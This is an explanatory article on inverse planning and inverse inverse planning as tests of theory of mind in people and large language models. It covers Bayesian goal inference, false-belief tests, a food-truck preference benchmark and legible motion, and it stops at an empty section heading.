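# Inverse reasoning and inverse inverse planning as tests of machine theory of mind

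## Theory of mind, actors and observers: what the two tasks ask

Inverse reasoning and inverse inverse planning are two kinds of puzzle about someone who moves and someone who watches. Cognitive scientists use such puzzles to study theory of mind, the ability to explain, predict and influence behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. Researchers have also given them to large language models (LLMs) and compared the models' answers with people's.

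Both puzzles start from ordinary situations. A man on his lunch break walks past a taco truck and then a noodle truck, goes around the corner to check another parking space, finds it empty, and walks back to the noodle truck. A colleague watching from a window can infer that he likes noodles better than tacos and, because he first walked past the noodle truck, that he was probably hoping for something he liked even more.

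Now suppose a woman is walking to a burger restaurant while a friend watches from across the square. A café lies in almost the same direction, and if she took the shortest path, her friend couldn't tell for half the walk which of the two she was heading for. So she sets off at a slight angle, away from the café. She walks a few extra steps, but her friend knows straight away where she is going.

The actor moves, and the observer watches and draws conclusions. The man at the trucks is doing forward planning. He picks actions that serve his goal, with no thought of who is watching. His colleague is doing inverse planning, which means inferring goals or beliefs from actions by asking which mental states would make those actions sensible. The woman in the square is doing inverse inverse planning. She chooses her path for the conclusion that an inverse-planning observer will draw from it. *Acting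 as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for animated characters, whose movements have to make sense to an audience.

### From actions back to goals

An observer cannot see a goal, and any single action fits several. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh the candidates:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

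The prior, P(goal), is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The likelihood, P(action | goal), is the probability that an actor with that goal would take the action. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability the observer gives each goal after seeing the action.

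Suppose the friend in the square gives burgers and coffee a probability of 0.5 each. The woman takes a step straight ahead. She would do that with probability 0.8 if she wanted burgers and 0.4 if she wanted coffee. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the posterior for burgers is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Another step with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.8. If the friend had started out thinking coffee was three times as likely as burgers, the first step would have raised the probability of burgers only to 0.4.

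The same arithmetic shows why an odd step can be worth taking. Suppose someone who wants a burger would veer to the side with probability 0.2, and someone who wants coffee would do so with probability 0.02. A person thinking only about lunch probably won't veer. But if they do, a friend who sees it and had no prior leaning will put the probability that they want a burger at 0.91.

The observer's inference depends on the likelihoods. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people get these from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett had called the principle of rationality, the general expectation that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs about the world. An observer with this expectation can imagine having each goal in turn, plan for it, and see how well the plan matches what the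 actor did.

The words "tend to" matter. If the observer expected perfect efficiency, one wasted step would push the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. Baker and colleagues therefore assumed that actors choose the best action only with some probability, according to a formula called softmax:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

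An action's value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal through that action. The number β sets how reliably the actor picks the better option. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. If the actor has two possible steps and one saves a unit of distance, the actor takes the better one with probability 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2.

To infer a person's goal, an observer needs some idea of what goals look like, as well as the assumption that the person is rational. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes that she has one fixed goal can only explain this as erratic behaviour. An observer who allows for other kinds of goals could conclude that she may have changed her mind, or that she may have just posted a letter on her way to somewhere else.

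To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall across the middle had a gap. When the alien went around the wall even though the gap offered a short cut to one of the goals, the volunteers rated that goal less likely because the alien could have used the short cut and didn't. When the wall was solid, going around it gave them no such reason to doubt the goal. A version of the model in which goals occasionally change had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings.

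That figure is less decisive than it looks, because a much cruder rule, which considers only the latest move and guesses whatever the alien was moving towards, had a correlation of 0.96. The two differed mainly on a small group of trials where the last few steps were ambiguous but the path as a whole was not. In a later experiment in the same paper, 23 people watched an alien make several trips and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A different model, which allowed for stops along the way, reached 0.96. The crude rule and the model with changing goals both reached only 0.54, and the researchers had to extend them before they could make such predictions at all. On most routes in the first experiment, though, an observer who reasons about goals and one who follows a rule of thumb would give much the same answers, so an experimenter has to design routes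 specifically to tell them apart, a difficulty that also applies to the tests of LLMs.

The maze studies also simplified a good deal. The researchers set the penalty for each step by hand and assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so its beliefs always matched reality. A later food-truck study dropped the assumption of full knowledge. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests of inverse planning also leave out social context, even for actions people commonly do around others, such as fetching food.

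### Orders of reasoning

Inverse inverse planning has inverse planning inside it, and inverse planning has forward planning inside it. Researchers number the layers. The order of a piece of reasoning is the depth of its nesting, and in the case of the square it runs like this:

- Order 0, an actor who ignores the observer: "I want a burger."
- Order 1, an observer who interprets that actor: "She wants a burger."
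- Order 2, an actor who anticipates that observer: "He will think that I want a burger."

The series can continue with an observer at order 3, who would realise that the woman's odd path is a message and read it as one. Premack and Woodruff (1978), the psychologists who introduced the term "theory of mind", remarked that people become uncomfortable after about four steps of such embedding.

An order describes how an actor reasons, which is often hard to infer from behaviour. If the café were on the opposite side of the square, the shortest path to the burgers would also be the clearest signal, and actors at orders 0 and 2 would take the same route. A test of order 2 therefore needs layouts in which the efficient route and the informative route differ.

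### The false-belief test and its critics

The worry that a correct answer might come from something simpler than theory of mind is as old as the term. Premack and Woodruff, who introduced it, showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They thought she understood what the person wanted, but conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out a simpler explanation, in which Sarah recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it.

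In 1983, the psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief test for children, in which the facts alone would give the wrong answer. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version with two dolls that became the standard illustration. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who considers what Sally believes will point to the basket, while one who answers from their own knowledge will point to the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

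Every child in the study got those control questions right. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschool children with an average age of about four and a half passed both rounds, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both rounds, all by pointing to where the marble really was. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), children around the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right on such tasks, typically in the preschool years.

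Researchers soon gave written versions of the test to LLMs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the best-known results. Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that a model could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Ullman made small changes to such stories so that the character no longer held a false belief. GPT-3.5, which had passed the originals, often missed the difference.

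Yi, Zhu and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (April 2026) that leading models now often pass tests based on short stories of the Sally and Anne kind, but still do worse than people on longer, more complicated stories. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be keeping track of the story. When they had a separate program work out where everyone and everything was after each event, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, improved from 61% to 88% on a benchmark of household scenes. People scored 82.5%. A low score on a complicated story may therefore have little to do with reasoning about beliefs.

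A high score on a simple story has the opposite problem, since a rule of thumb may be enough to earn it. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of Harold, who saw a food truck in the north lot this morning, before it moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north at lunchtime by thinking about what he believes. But she could make the same prediction without considering his beliefs if she had noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck.

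The rule stops being useful once Grace wants to change what Harold does. Suppose he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. The door he uses then predicts where he will eat, but urging him to use the south door wouldn't help, because he would walk out and turn north. Grace has to know why he goes north. If she sees that he has a mistaken belief, she can tell him to look out of the south window. This is the basis for the other part of the complaint. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls tests like Sally and Anne "spectatorial", because the person taking the test predicts how a situation will turn out but has no part in it.

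None of this proves that the children or models that pass are using a rule of thumb. Ho and colleagues think that people switch to a causal understanding of minds when a situation is new to them. If Harold reached the north lot and found a gorilla there, Grace's experience of his lunch habits would not help her predict what he would do. Requiring the test-taker to act does not rule out rules of thumb either. People often influence each other by habit, repeating whatever worked last time without any model of the other person's mind. A test-taker who had only learned that detours earn good marks would get the same results as one who had thought about the observer.

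Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence*, built their benchmark partly in response to the criticism that LLMs pass the standard tests by using superficial rules. The benchmark turns the two everyday cases into puzzles on a five-by-five grid. In the inverse reasoning task (IR), the test-taker observes an actor's route among several food trucks and infers the actor's order of preference. The test-taker is still a spectator, as in the question about Sally, but infers desire from behaviour instead of predicting behaviour from belief. In the inverse inverse planning task (IIP), the test-taker takes the actor's place and chooses among four routes, given two restaurants. The route should show a cooperative observer, early and clearly, which restaurant the actor prefers, without making the actor walk much further than necessary. The benchmark contains 487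 IR problems and 500 IIP problems. Wang and colleagues gave a selection of them to 75 people and the whole set to three OpenAI models released by the end of 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4. They also wrote a Bayesian model of both tasks and compared it with the answers.

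## The observer's task: working out preferences from a route

### The food-truck study

The inverse reasoning task grew out of an experiment about a student looking for lunch, reported in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). The experiment uses a drawing of a small campus with a building in the middle and a parking spot on either side of it. Three food trucks serve the campus: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. With only two spots, at least one truck is always missing, and on some days a spot stays empty. When the student leaves his office, he can see the near spot, but the building hides the far one.

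In the study's main example, the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so an observer who looked only at what the student walked towards could not have identified it as his favourite.

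Baker and colleagues made 78 such scenarios by varying the trucks, the obstacles, the starting point and the path. They excluded five in which the path made no sense for a rational student, and analysed the ratings that 16 people gave to the other 73. Each person rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers compared the average ratings with a Bayesian model that works by inverse planning, like the models in the 2009 maze studies. The new model also gives the student beliefs, which can be wrong at the start and change as he sees more of the campus.

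The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version where the student always knows where every truck is, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs, which is unsurprising because such a student is never mistaken and never needs to look. A rule of thumb based only on which way the student moved reached 0.62 for desires and 0.77 for beliefs, but the belief result required fitting five weights to the belief ratings.

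The 0.91 for desires also comes largely from big differences between a few kinds of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven kinds, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings varied between the seven kinds but hardly at all within them, and once the researchers controlled for the kind of scenario, the model's finer predictions had almost no relation to the ratings. People seem to have relied on the outline of the route: what the student had seen, where he went next, and whether he came back.

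Even part of the route may be enough to infer preferences. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, gave a program a single still picture of the student beside the wall, with the Korean truck on the near side and the Lebanese truck on the far side. When he was heading back towards the Korean truck, the program inferred that he had seen both trucks and that his favourite was Mexican. When he was heading the other way, it favoured the explanation that he didn't know what was behind the wall, and gave a high probability to Korean being his least favourite. The researchers did not collect human judgements for this example, so it shows only that the picture contains enough information for these inferences.

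### Building the puzzle

Wang and colleagues made the campus problem larger and gave it exact answers. Their version has five trucks, X, Y, Z, M and N, and a five-by-five grid with four parking slots. Each day four of the trucks turn up and take the slots at random. In what follows, N is absent. Five trucks can be ranked in 120 orders of preference, compared with only six for three trucks.

The actor wants to find its favourite truck but doesn't know where any of the trucks are. It can see only the eight cells around it, and walls block some of those, so it has to explore. The observer sees the whole map and the complete route. If the actor sets off away from M, the observer can't conclude that the actor dislikes M, because it may not have seen M yet.

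Random parking makes the puzzle simpler in one respect than the one in the 2017 study. The student could have had a hunch about what was behind the building, but the actor in the IR task has no reason to expect a particular truck in a particular slot, and the observer is tested only on preferences. The slots are always full, so an actor that has seen four trucks knows that the fifth isn't there.

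Wang and colleagues assume that preferences are strict and stable. Strict preferences mean that the actor can compare every pair of options, with no ties and no cycles, such as preferring tacos to noodles, noodles to burgers and burgers to tacos. Stable preferences stay the same everywhere on the map and throughout the walk. Without stability, an actor might turn round because its preferences had changed.

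Real people's preferences are messier than a fixed ranking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that can infer from a short walk whether someone's preferences shift over time. In one experiment, 120 people judged explanations for the behaviour of an agent who had earlier shown a liking for a vegetarian café. The explanations included a wish for variety and a fondness for long walks, neither of which can be expressed as a ranking of five trucks.

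The benchmark's 487 IR problems are of three types, which differ in how the actor's search ends.

| Type | Problems | What the actor does | What follows | Orders left (of 120) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 283 | Stops at M before seeing every truck | M is above X, Y, Z and N | 24 | 2.3 bits |
| Last | 86 | Sees all four and takes the last one, Y | Y is above X, Z and M; N could be anywhere | 30 | 2.0 bits |
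| Previsited | 118 | Sees all four and goes back to Z | N is above Z, and Z is above X, Y and M | 6 | 4.3 bits |

### What each route reveals

The answers follow from a simple rule. The actor keeps looking until it finds its favourite truck, and if it has looked everywhere and the favourite isn't there, it takes the available truck it likes most.

An actor that stops at M with part of the campus unexplored must have found its favourite, because otherwise it would have kept going. The route is consistent with all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings of the other four trucks.

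When the actor takes the last truck it comes to, Y, there are two possible explanations. Either Y is its favourite and happened to be in the last slot, or its favourite is N, which it looked for everywhere and didn't find, and the best of the rest happened to be the one it saw last. In both cases the actor prefers Y to X, Z and M, which is true of 30 of the 120 possible preference orders. Y is the overall favourite in 24 of those and N in the other six. If all 120 orders were equally likely to begin with, the observer should be 80% sure that Y is the favourite, and nothing in the route can make the observer surer.

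The observer learns much more if the actor goes back to Z. The actor saw Z and walked on, so Z isn't its favourite. It also saw X, Y and M and took none of them, so its favourite must be N, the truck that isn't on the map. Z comes second, since the actor settled for it once it knew N was absent. X, Y and M could follow in any order, which leaves six possible rankings. People made this inference about the Mexican truck.

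The last column of the table measures how far each route narrows down the possible preference orders. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so a route that reduces 120 orders to 24 provides log₂(120/24), or 2.3 bits. Finding the complete order would take 6.9 bits. No route in the benchmark provides that much, so a good observer also has to recognise which parts of the order they cannot know.

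The mix of problems is close to what random parking would produce. With random parking, an actor that came across the trucks one at a time would find its favourite among the first three and stop early on 60% of days, end at the last truck on 25%, and go back to an earlier one on 15%. In the benchmark the shares are 58%, 18% and 24%, so the most informative routes, those that go back, turn up more often than they would by chance.

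Wang and colleagues score the answers in three ways. The Favorite rule checks only which truck is ranked first, the Visible rule checks the order of the four trucks on the map, and the Strict rule checks the whole order, including the absent truck, N. Suppose the actor goes back to Z, and the test-taker ranks Z first, then the other three trucks on the map, and N last. This answer passes under Visible but fails under the other two rules because N should be first. The choice of rule makes a big difference to the results. Without a solved example, GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 72% under Favorite and 21% under Strict.

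Routes that end at the last truck are awkward to score. The paper gives the position of N as undetermined, but does not specify how the Strict rule scores an answer that assigns N a position. The Favorite rule has a similar problem, because the favourite could be Y or N.

An observer could get most of the problems right under the Favorite rule without considering what the actor had seen, simply by assuming that the favourite is always the truck where the actor ended up. This observer would be right on all 283 early stops and wrong on all 118 returns. They would score 76% if Y counts as correct on the other 86 problems, and 58% if it doesn't.

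### If walking costs something

All of these answers assume that the actor will search the entire campus for its favourite food if it has to. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the actor looks for its favourite "regardless of cost", and their model sets the actor's sensitivity to cost at zero. Yet the model also assumes that the actor takes the shortest route for a given order of visits. These assumptions can both hold only if the actor always puts food first, however slight its preference, and uses distance only to break ties.

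Now suppose the actor minds walking. It has seen two trucks and is standing next to its second favourite. Its favourite is one of the three trucks it hasn't seen, and two of those three are in the remaining slots, so the chance that the favourite is on campus is 2/3. If the actor carries on and its favourite is absent, it will have to walk back to where it is now. Stopping is therefore sensible if the expected burden of carrying on, including any walk back, is more than 2/3 of what the actor would gain by getting its favourite.

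Suppose the favourite is worth 10 to the actor and the second favourite 7. The gain is 3, so the actor should give up at most 2 on further search. If each step subtracts 0.25, that allows eight steps, the distance between opposite corners of the grid without moving diagonally. An actor that expects to walk further should stay and eat.

Economists study this kind of decision as Pandora's box problem. A searcher faces a number of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a price for opening it. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that the best strategy needs only one number for each box, which depends on that box alone. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) defines this number, the reservation value ζ, by the equation

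E[max(0, X − ζ)] = c

where X is the prize, c is the price of opening the box and E stands for the average over possible prizes. A searcher who already has a prize worth ζ is indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation value, and to stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

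We can treat the unexplored part of the campus as one box. It contains a prize of 10 with probability 2/3, and otherwise nothing better than what the actor has already found. The equation becomes 2/3 × (10 − ζ) = c. With a cost of 2, the reservation value ζ is 7, the same break-even point as before. With a cost of zero it is 10, so the actor accepts only its favourite while there is somewhere left to look. The benchmark's rule of behaviour is this zero-cost case, and any cost above zero lowers the reservation value.

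The same theory explains why the observer can ignore the order in which the actor visits the slots. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) notes that when all boxes have the same reservation value, every search order is optimal. When parking is random and walking is free, every slot is equally good to visit first, so going left first reveals nothing about the actor's preferences.

A campus with walking costs is harder to analyse than a row of boxes. One slot may lie behind another, and *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* finds that the best strategy becomes much more complex when the searcher can't open the boxes in any order. Each truck the actor rules out also makes the next one more likely to be its favourite. For the actor beside its second favourite, the chance of finding the favourite is 1/3 at the next slot and, if it isn't there, 1/2 at the one after. Suppose each slot costs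 the same to check and walking back is free. Checking only the next slot is worthwhile if it costs less than 1/3 of the gain, but planning to check both if necessary is worthwhile if each check costs less than 2/5 of the gain. An actor that thinks only one slot ahead will sometimes stop too soon, so an observer would need to know how far ahead it plans.

Costs weaken the observer's inference most when the actor stops early, and early stops make up more than half of the benchmark. Suppose the actor passes X and stops at M, and the observer knows that an actor in this position would also settle for its second favourite. M is the favourite in 24 orders, as before. In another 18, M comes second to a truck the actor hasn't seen. With 42 possible orders, the probability that M is the favourite drops from 100% to 57%.

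The official answer can also be wrong when the actor takes the last truck. The actor may have finished its search next to Y, which is worth 6, while Z, worth 7, is six steps back. Walking back would reduce its total reward by 1.5, and Z is worth only 1 more than Y, so it eats at Y even though it likes Z better.

The answer for an actor that goes back to Z is much better supported. The actor left Z and walked further to look for something it would like more. It then turned down everything else it found and walked back, so it must have been hoping for N. The answer may still be wrong about a truck that the actor saw before Z and that is now even further away. The actor might prefer that truck to Z but not think it worth the walk.

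Good evidence suggests that people take the effort of walking into account. Baker and colleagues tested a version of their model in which walking took no effort. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.75 for desires but only 0.10 for beliefs. If walking takes no effort, the student might as well look behind the building whatever he expects to find there, so his looking reveals little about his expectations. This result doesn't count directly against the benchmark, because the actor in the IR task still takes the shortest way from truck to truck, whereas this version of the model dropped efficiency altogether. A closer parallel is the student who went straight to the near truck without checking the far spot. Both the people and the full model drew weaker conclusions about his tastes than when he had looked at both spots.

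Children can also take effort into account. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet, Ernie, who found a tall box tiring to climb and a short one easy. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box, he took the watermelon. Although he had chosen each treat once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. When the treats were on the table beside the boxes, so both were equally easy to reach, 7 of 16 picked the corresponding treat, about the number expected from guessing.

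People also stop early when they are the ones searching. In an experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin), most participants went through the options one by one and stopped when they found one that was good enough. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) draws the general lesson that choosing one option over another reveals a preference if the chooser knows all the options. If the search was incomplete, the chooser may not have known about a better one.

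A puzzle can still specify how the actor behaves. In a second experiment in the 2017 study, 176 people saw an actor's path and had to work out where three food carts were. The researchers told them which carts he preferred and that he would always keep searching until he found the best one that was open. With an instruction like that, the benchmark's answers are correct, but the test-taker applies a stated rule instead of judging how far someone would walk for lunch. Without it, a test-taker who answers that M is probably the actor's first or second choice has reasoned well but is marked wrong.

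A designer who wants to test that judgement could make walking reduce the value of a plan. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat a plan's value as its reward minus its cost, and the same formula would work on the grid. The test could show the same route twice, once with an actor who has the whole afternoon free and once with one whose class starts in five minutes. Stopping early at M is strong evidence of a favourite in the first case and weak evidence in the second. A test-taker who had only learned that the actor stops at its favourite would give the same answer to both.

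The designer could also leave the cost unstated and show several walks by the same actor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) proves that a similar approach works for an agent looking for a hidden target. By watching the agent in several environments, an analyst can check whether its searches are optimal and, if they are, solve a set of linear inequalities to estimate the range of its possible search costs.

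People seem able to do something similar. *The naïve utility calculus* reports that a model that infers costs and rewards together matched people's judgements about agents navigating complex scenes better than simple goal-inference models did. In a version of the IR task with several maps, an actor that walked ten steps back to Z on Monday would be unlikely to have stopped at M on Tuesday just to save two steps.

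## The actor's task: choosing a route that tells a watcher what you want

The actor in the IR task ignores whoever is watching, but the actor in the IIP task has to take the watcher into account. The idea comes from computer animation.

### Planning for an audience

Chandra and colleagues begin with a baby that can crawl towards a candy or a cupcake. If it moves south, it probably wants the candy, though it might still want the cupcake. Someone animating a baby that wants the cupcake could send it west instead, for the same reason that the woman in the square set off at an angle.

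An ordinary planning program looks for the action that best achieves the character's goal. Chandra and colleagues' program looks for the action that maximises

P(baby wants cupcake | action)

The program computes the posterior of a simulated observer who does inverse planning. It therefore needs a model of the observer and a way to search for actions that lead the observer to the intended conclusion.

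Most of the examples take place in a kitchen laid out as a grid, with a robot and a living cube of cheese. The floor has a pink tile and a green tile, and either character may want to sit on one of them. The cheese is weak and succeeds in only 60% of its attempts to move, but the robot can push it. A number, ρ, represents the robot's attitude toward the cheese. Whenever the cheese earns a reward, the robot earns ρ times that reward on top of its own, so the robot helps if ρ is positive, hinders if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. With five values of ρ, two possible goals for the cheese and three for the robot (pink, green or neither), the observer has 30 hypotheses. It starts with equal confidence in all of them and applies Bayes' rule after every move.

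To show the robot helping, the program searches for a script σ, a sequence of T moves, that maximises

f_help(σ) = Σ P(ρ > 0 | σ₁:ₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here σ₁:ₜ is the script up to move t. Because the sum includes the observer's belief after every move, a script scores better if it makes the robot's attitude clear early. Two of the five values of ρ are positive, so the observer begins 40% sure that the robot is helpful. In a script of 15 moves, the observer's beliefs add up to 13.5 if the observer is 90% sure from the first move onwards, but to 8.5 if the observer stays at 40% for ten moves and then jumps to 90%.

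The program tries 500 random starting positions. From each, it builds a script one move at a time, always adding the move that gives the best score so far. In the resulting animation, the cheese sets off towards the pink tile, and the robot pushes it there and steps back. The researchers also made an animation by ordinary planning, in which a helpful robot and the cheese did what was best for them. The cheese went to the pink tile without needing help and the robot went to the green one, so the robot looked just like an indifferent one.

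A program that searches for scripts that convince a simulated observer will also find some that would convince nobody else. Chandra and colleagues' program could even decide whether each of the cheese's attempts to move succeeded. They therefore gave the observer extra hypotheses in which a character moves at random, and rewarded scripts that made both characters look rational. They also penalised scripts in which the cheese's success rate strayed from 60%.

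In a test of the method, 98 online viewers each watched a random selection from a set of animations, which had 20 for each combination of attitude and planning method. The viewers said whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that the animation was unclear. When the robot was meant to be helping, 73% of responses to the audience-based animations were correct, against 6% for ordinary planning. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. For indifference, they were 73% and 75%. Ordinary planning did well there because it often produced animations in which the two characters had nothing to do with each other.

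Some of this advantage comes from the starting position. The audience-based program could pick one that gave the robot a chance to help, while the ordinary planner had to start from a random one. An actor in the IIP task has to work with the map it is given, so the gap between 73% and 6% probably overstates how much it could gain by choosing a better route.

The method can also lead viewers to a false conclusion. In a second study, 35 viewers watched hopping lamps drag boxes up a hill and judged which of two boxes was heavier. The program had animated some lamps to struggle with a light box as if it were heavy. When the other lamp pulled an equally light box without pretending, 95.7% of viewers thought the struggling lamp had the heavier one. Even when the other box was five times as heavy, 68.6% did. The IIP task excludes this kind of pretence by giving the actor a real preference to communicate.

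### Legible motion

Roboticists had worked on a similar problem ten years earlier. When a person and a robot clear a table together, the person needs to know which object the robot is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. If two bottles stand close together, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for most of the movement the robot could be reaching for either. Swinging the hand out to the right first is less predictable but more legible.

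Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned legibility into a score. Their observer compares the cost of the movement so far, plus the cheapest way to finish it, with the cheapest way to reach the same goal from the start. If the cost is simply the distance walked, the formula becomes

P(goal | route so far) ∝ exp(−extra distance) × P(goal)

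The extra distance is how much longer the whole trip will be than the shortest trip to that goal, assuming that the actor goes there directly from now on. A legible route gives the true goal a high probability throughout, especially near the beginning:

legibility = Σ P(true goal | route up to t) × f(t) / Σ f(t)

The original uses integrals because a robot's arm moves continuously. The function f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's total duration.

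Suppose an actor stands in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid and can't move diagonally. Restaurant X is in the top left corner and restaurant Y is in the top right, so each is six steps away, two sideways and four up. The observer starts out with no opinion about which one the actor prefers.

If the actor steps left, reaching X still takes six steps in total, but reaching Y now takes eight. X gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, and Y gets exp(−2) = 0.135. The probability of X is therefore 1/1.135, or 0.88. If the actor steps up instead, reaching either restaurant still takes six steps, and the probability of X stays at 0.50.

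| After step | Left twice, then up | Up four times, then left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With f(t) = T − t, the two routes have legibility scores of 0.95 and 0.53. The routes are equally long, so an actor who thinks about the observer can make the goal much clearer without traveling farther.

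The distance already walked is the same whichever restaurant the actor prefers, so it cancels out of the formula when the observer compares the two. The observer's judgment therefore depends only on where the actor is standing now, however strange the route there was. Dragan and Srinivasa found that, with two goals, their program could keep improving a movement's score by making it swing further and further out to the side.

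At some point, an exaggerated movement stops making sense to real observers, who may decide that the robot is broken or after something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the cost of the movement, and call this limit a trust region. To find the right limit, they showed each of 297 people one of seven movements by a dot, ranging from a straight line to a very wide curve, and asked them to stop the video when they knew the goal. Legibility was highest with a cost limit of 40, and raising the limit as far as 320 brought no further gain.

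That measure was incomplete because most people who saw the widest curve stopped the video almost immediately. In a follow-up, 90 people watched half of a movement and were more confident of the right goal with the limit of 40 than with either the straight line or the limit of 320. Those who saw the widest curve were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal. Chandra and colleagues address the same problem inside the observer model by adding the hypothesis that a character may be moving at random.

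It is also hard to know which movements observers regard as efficient. In an earlier experiment with 432 people, participants correctly guessed the goal sooner when a dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm moved legibly, although the effect was small. People also found the direct reach more predictable for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A grid avoids most of this problem because counting steps is a natural way to measure effort there.

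Research on legibility has since spread from movements to plans made up of separate actions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes an algorithm from 2019 that can make a plan easier or harder to read, depending on the rule that guides its search.

### Showing and doing

People also change their routes when they want to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to move to one of three marked goals on a small grid. Half only had to reach the goal. The others had to show a partner where the reward was, and would earn a bonus if the partner did well. One goal was up and to the right, and another was at the lower right. Going up first showed much more clearly which of these a person wanted than going right first, which could lead to either.

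For two of the goals, the researchers had identified in advance which route would be more informative. People who were showing took that route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. The showing group did this even though their partner would eventually see them reach the goal.

The researchers' model of showing has the same structure as the animation program. It starts with an observer who thinks that the actor is just doing the task, and makes each route more probable the more strongly it would lead that observer to the right answer:

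P(route | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | route)^α

The number α sets how strongly the actor favours informative routes. For the lower-right goal, the model wrongly predicted no difference between showing and doing. People who were showing were more likely to swerve on the way. The researchers suggest that they may have swerved to signal that they were heading "directly" for the goal. If so, they expected an observer to interpret movements differently from the observer in the model.

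In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, some safe and some that lost them points. Those showing which colours were safe wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. These loops lost them no points because the tiles were safe, and the two groups won about the same number of points. In the IIP task, a loop has the drawback of making the actor's route longer.

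In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether the showing worked by giving new people 464 routes from the coloured-tile task and asking them to judge which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high for routes by people who had been showing as for routes by people who had not. Telling the observers that the actor was trying to communicate also raised the odds, but only by a factor of 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the routes themselves.

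### Four routes to a restaurant

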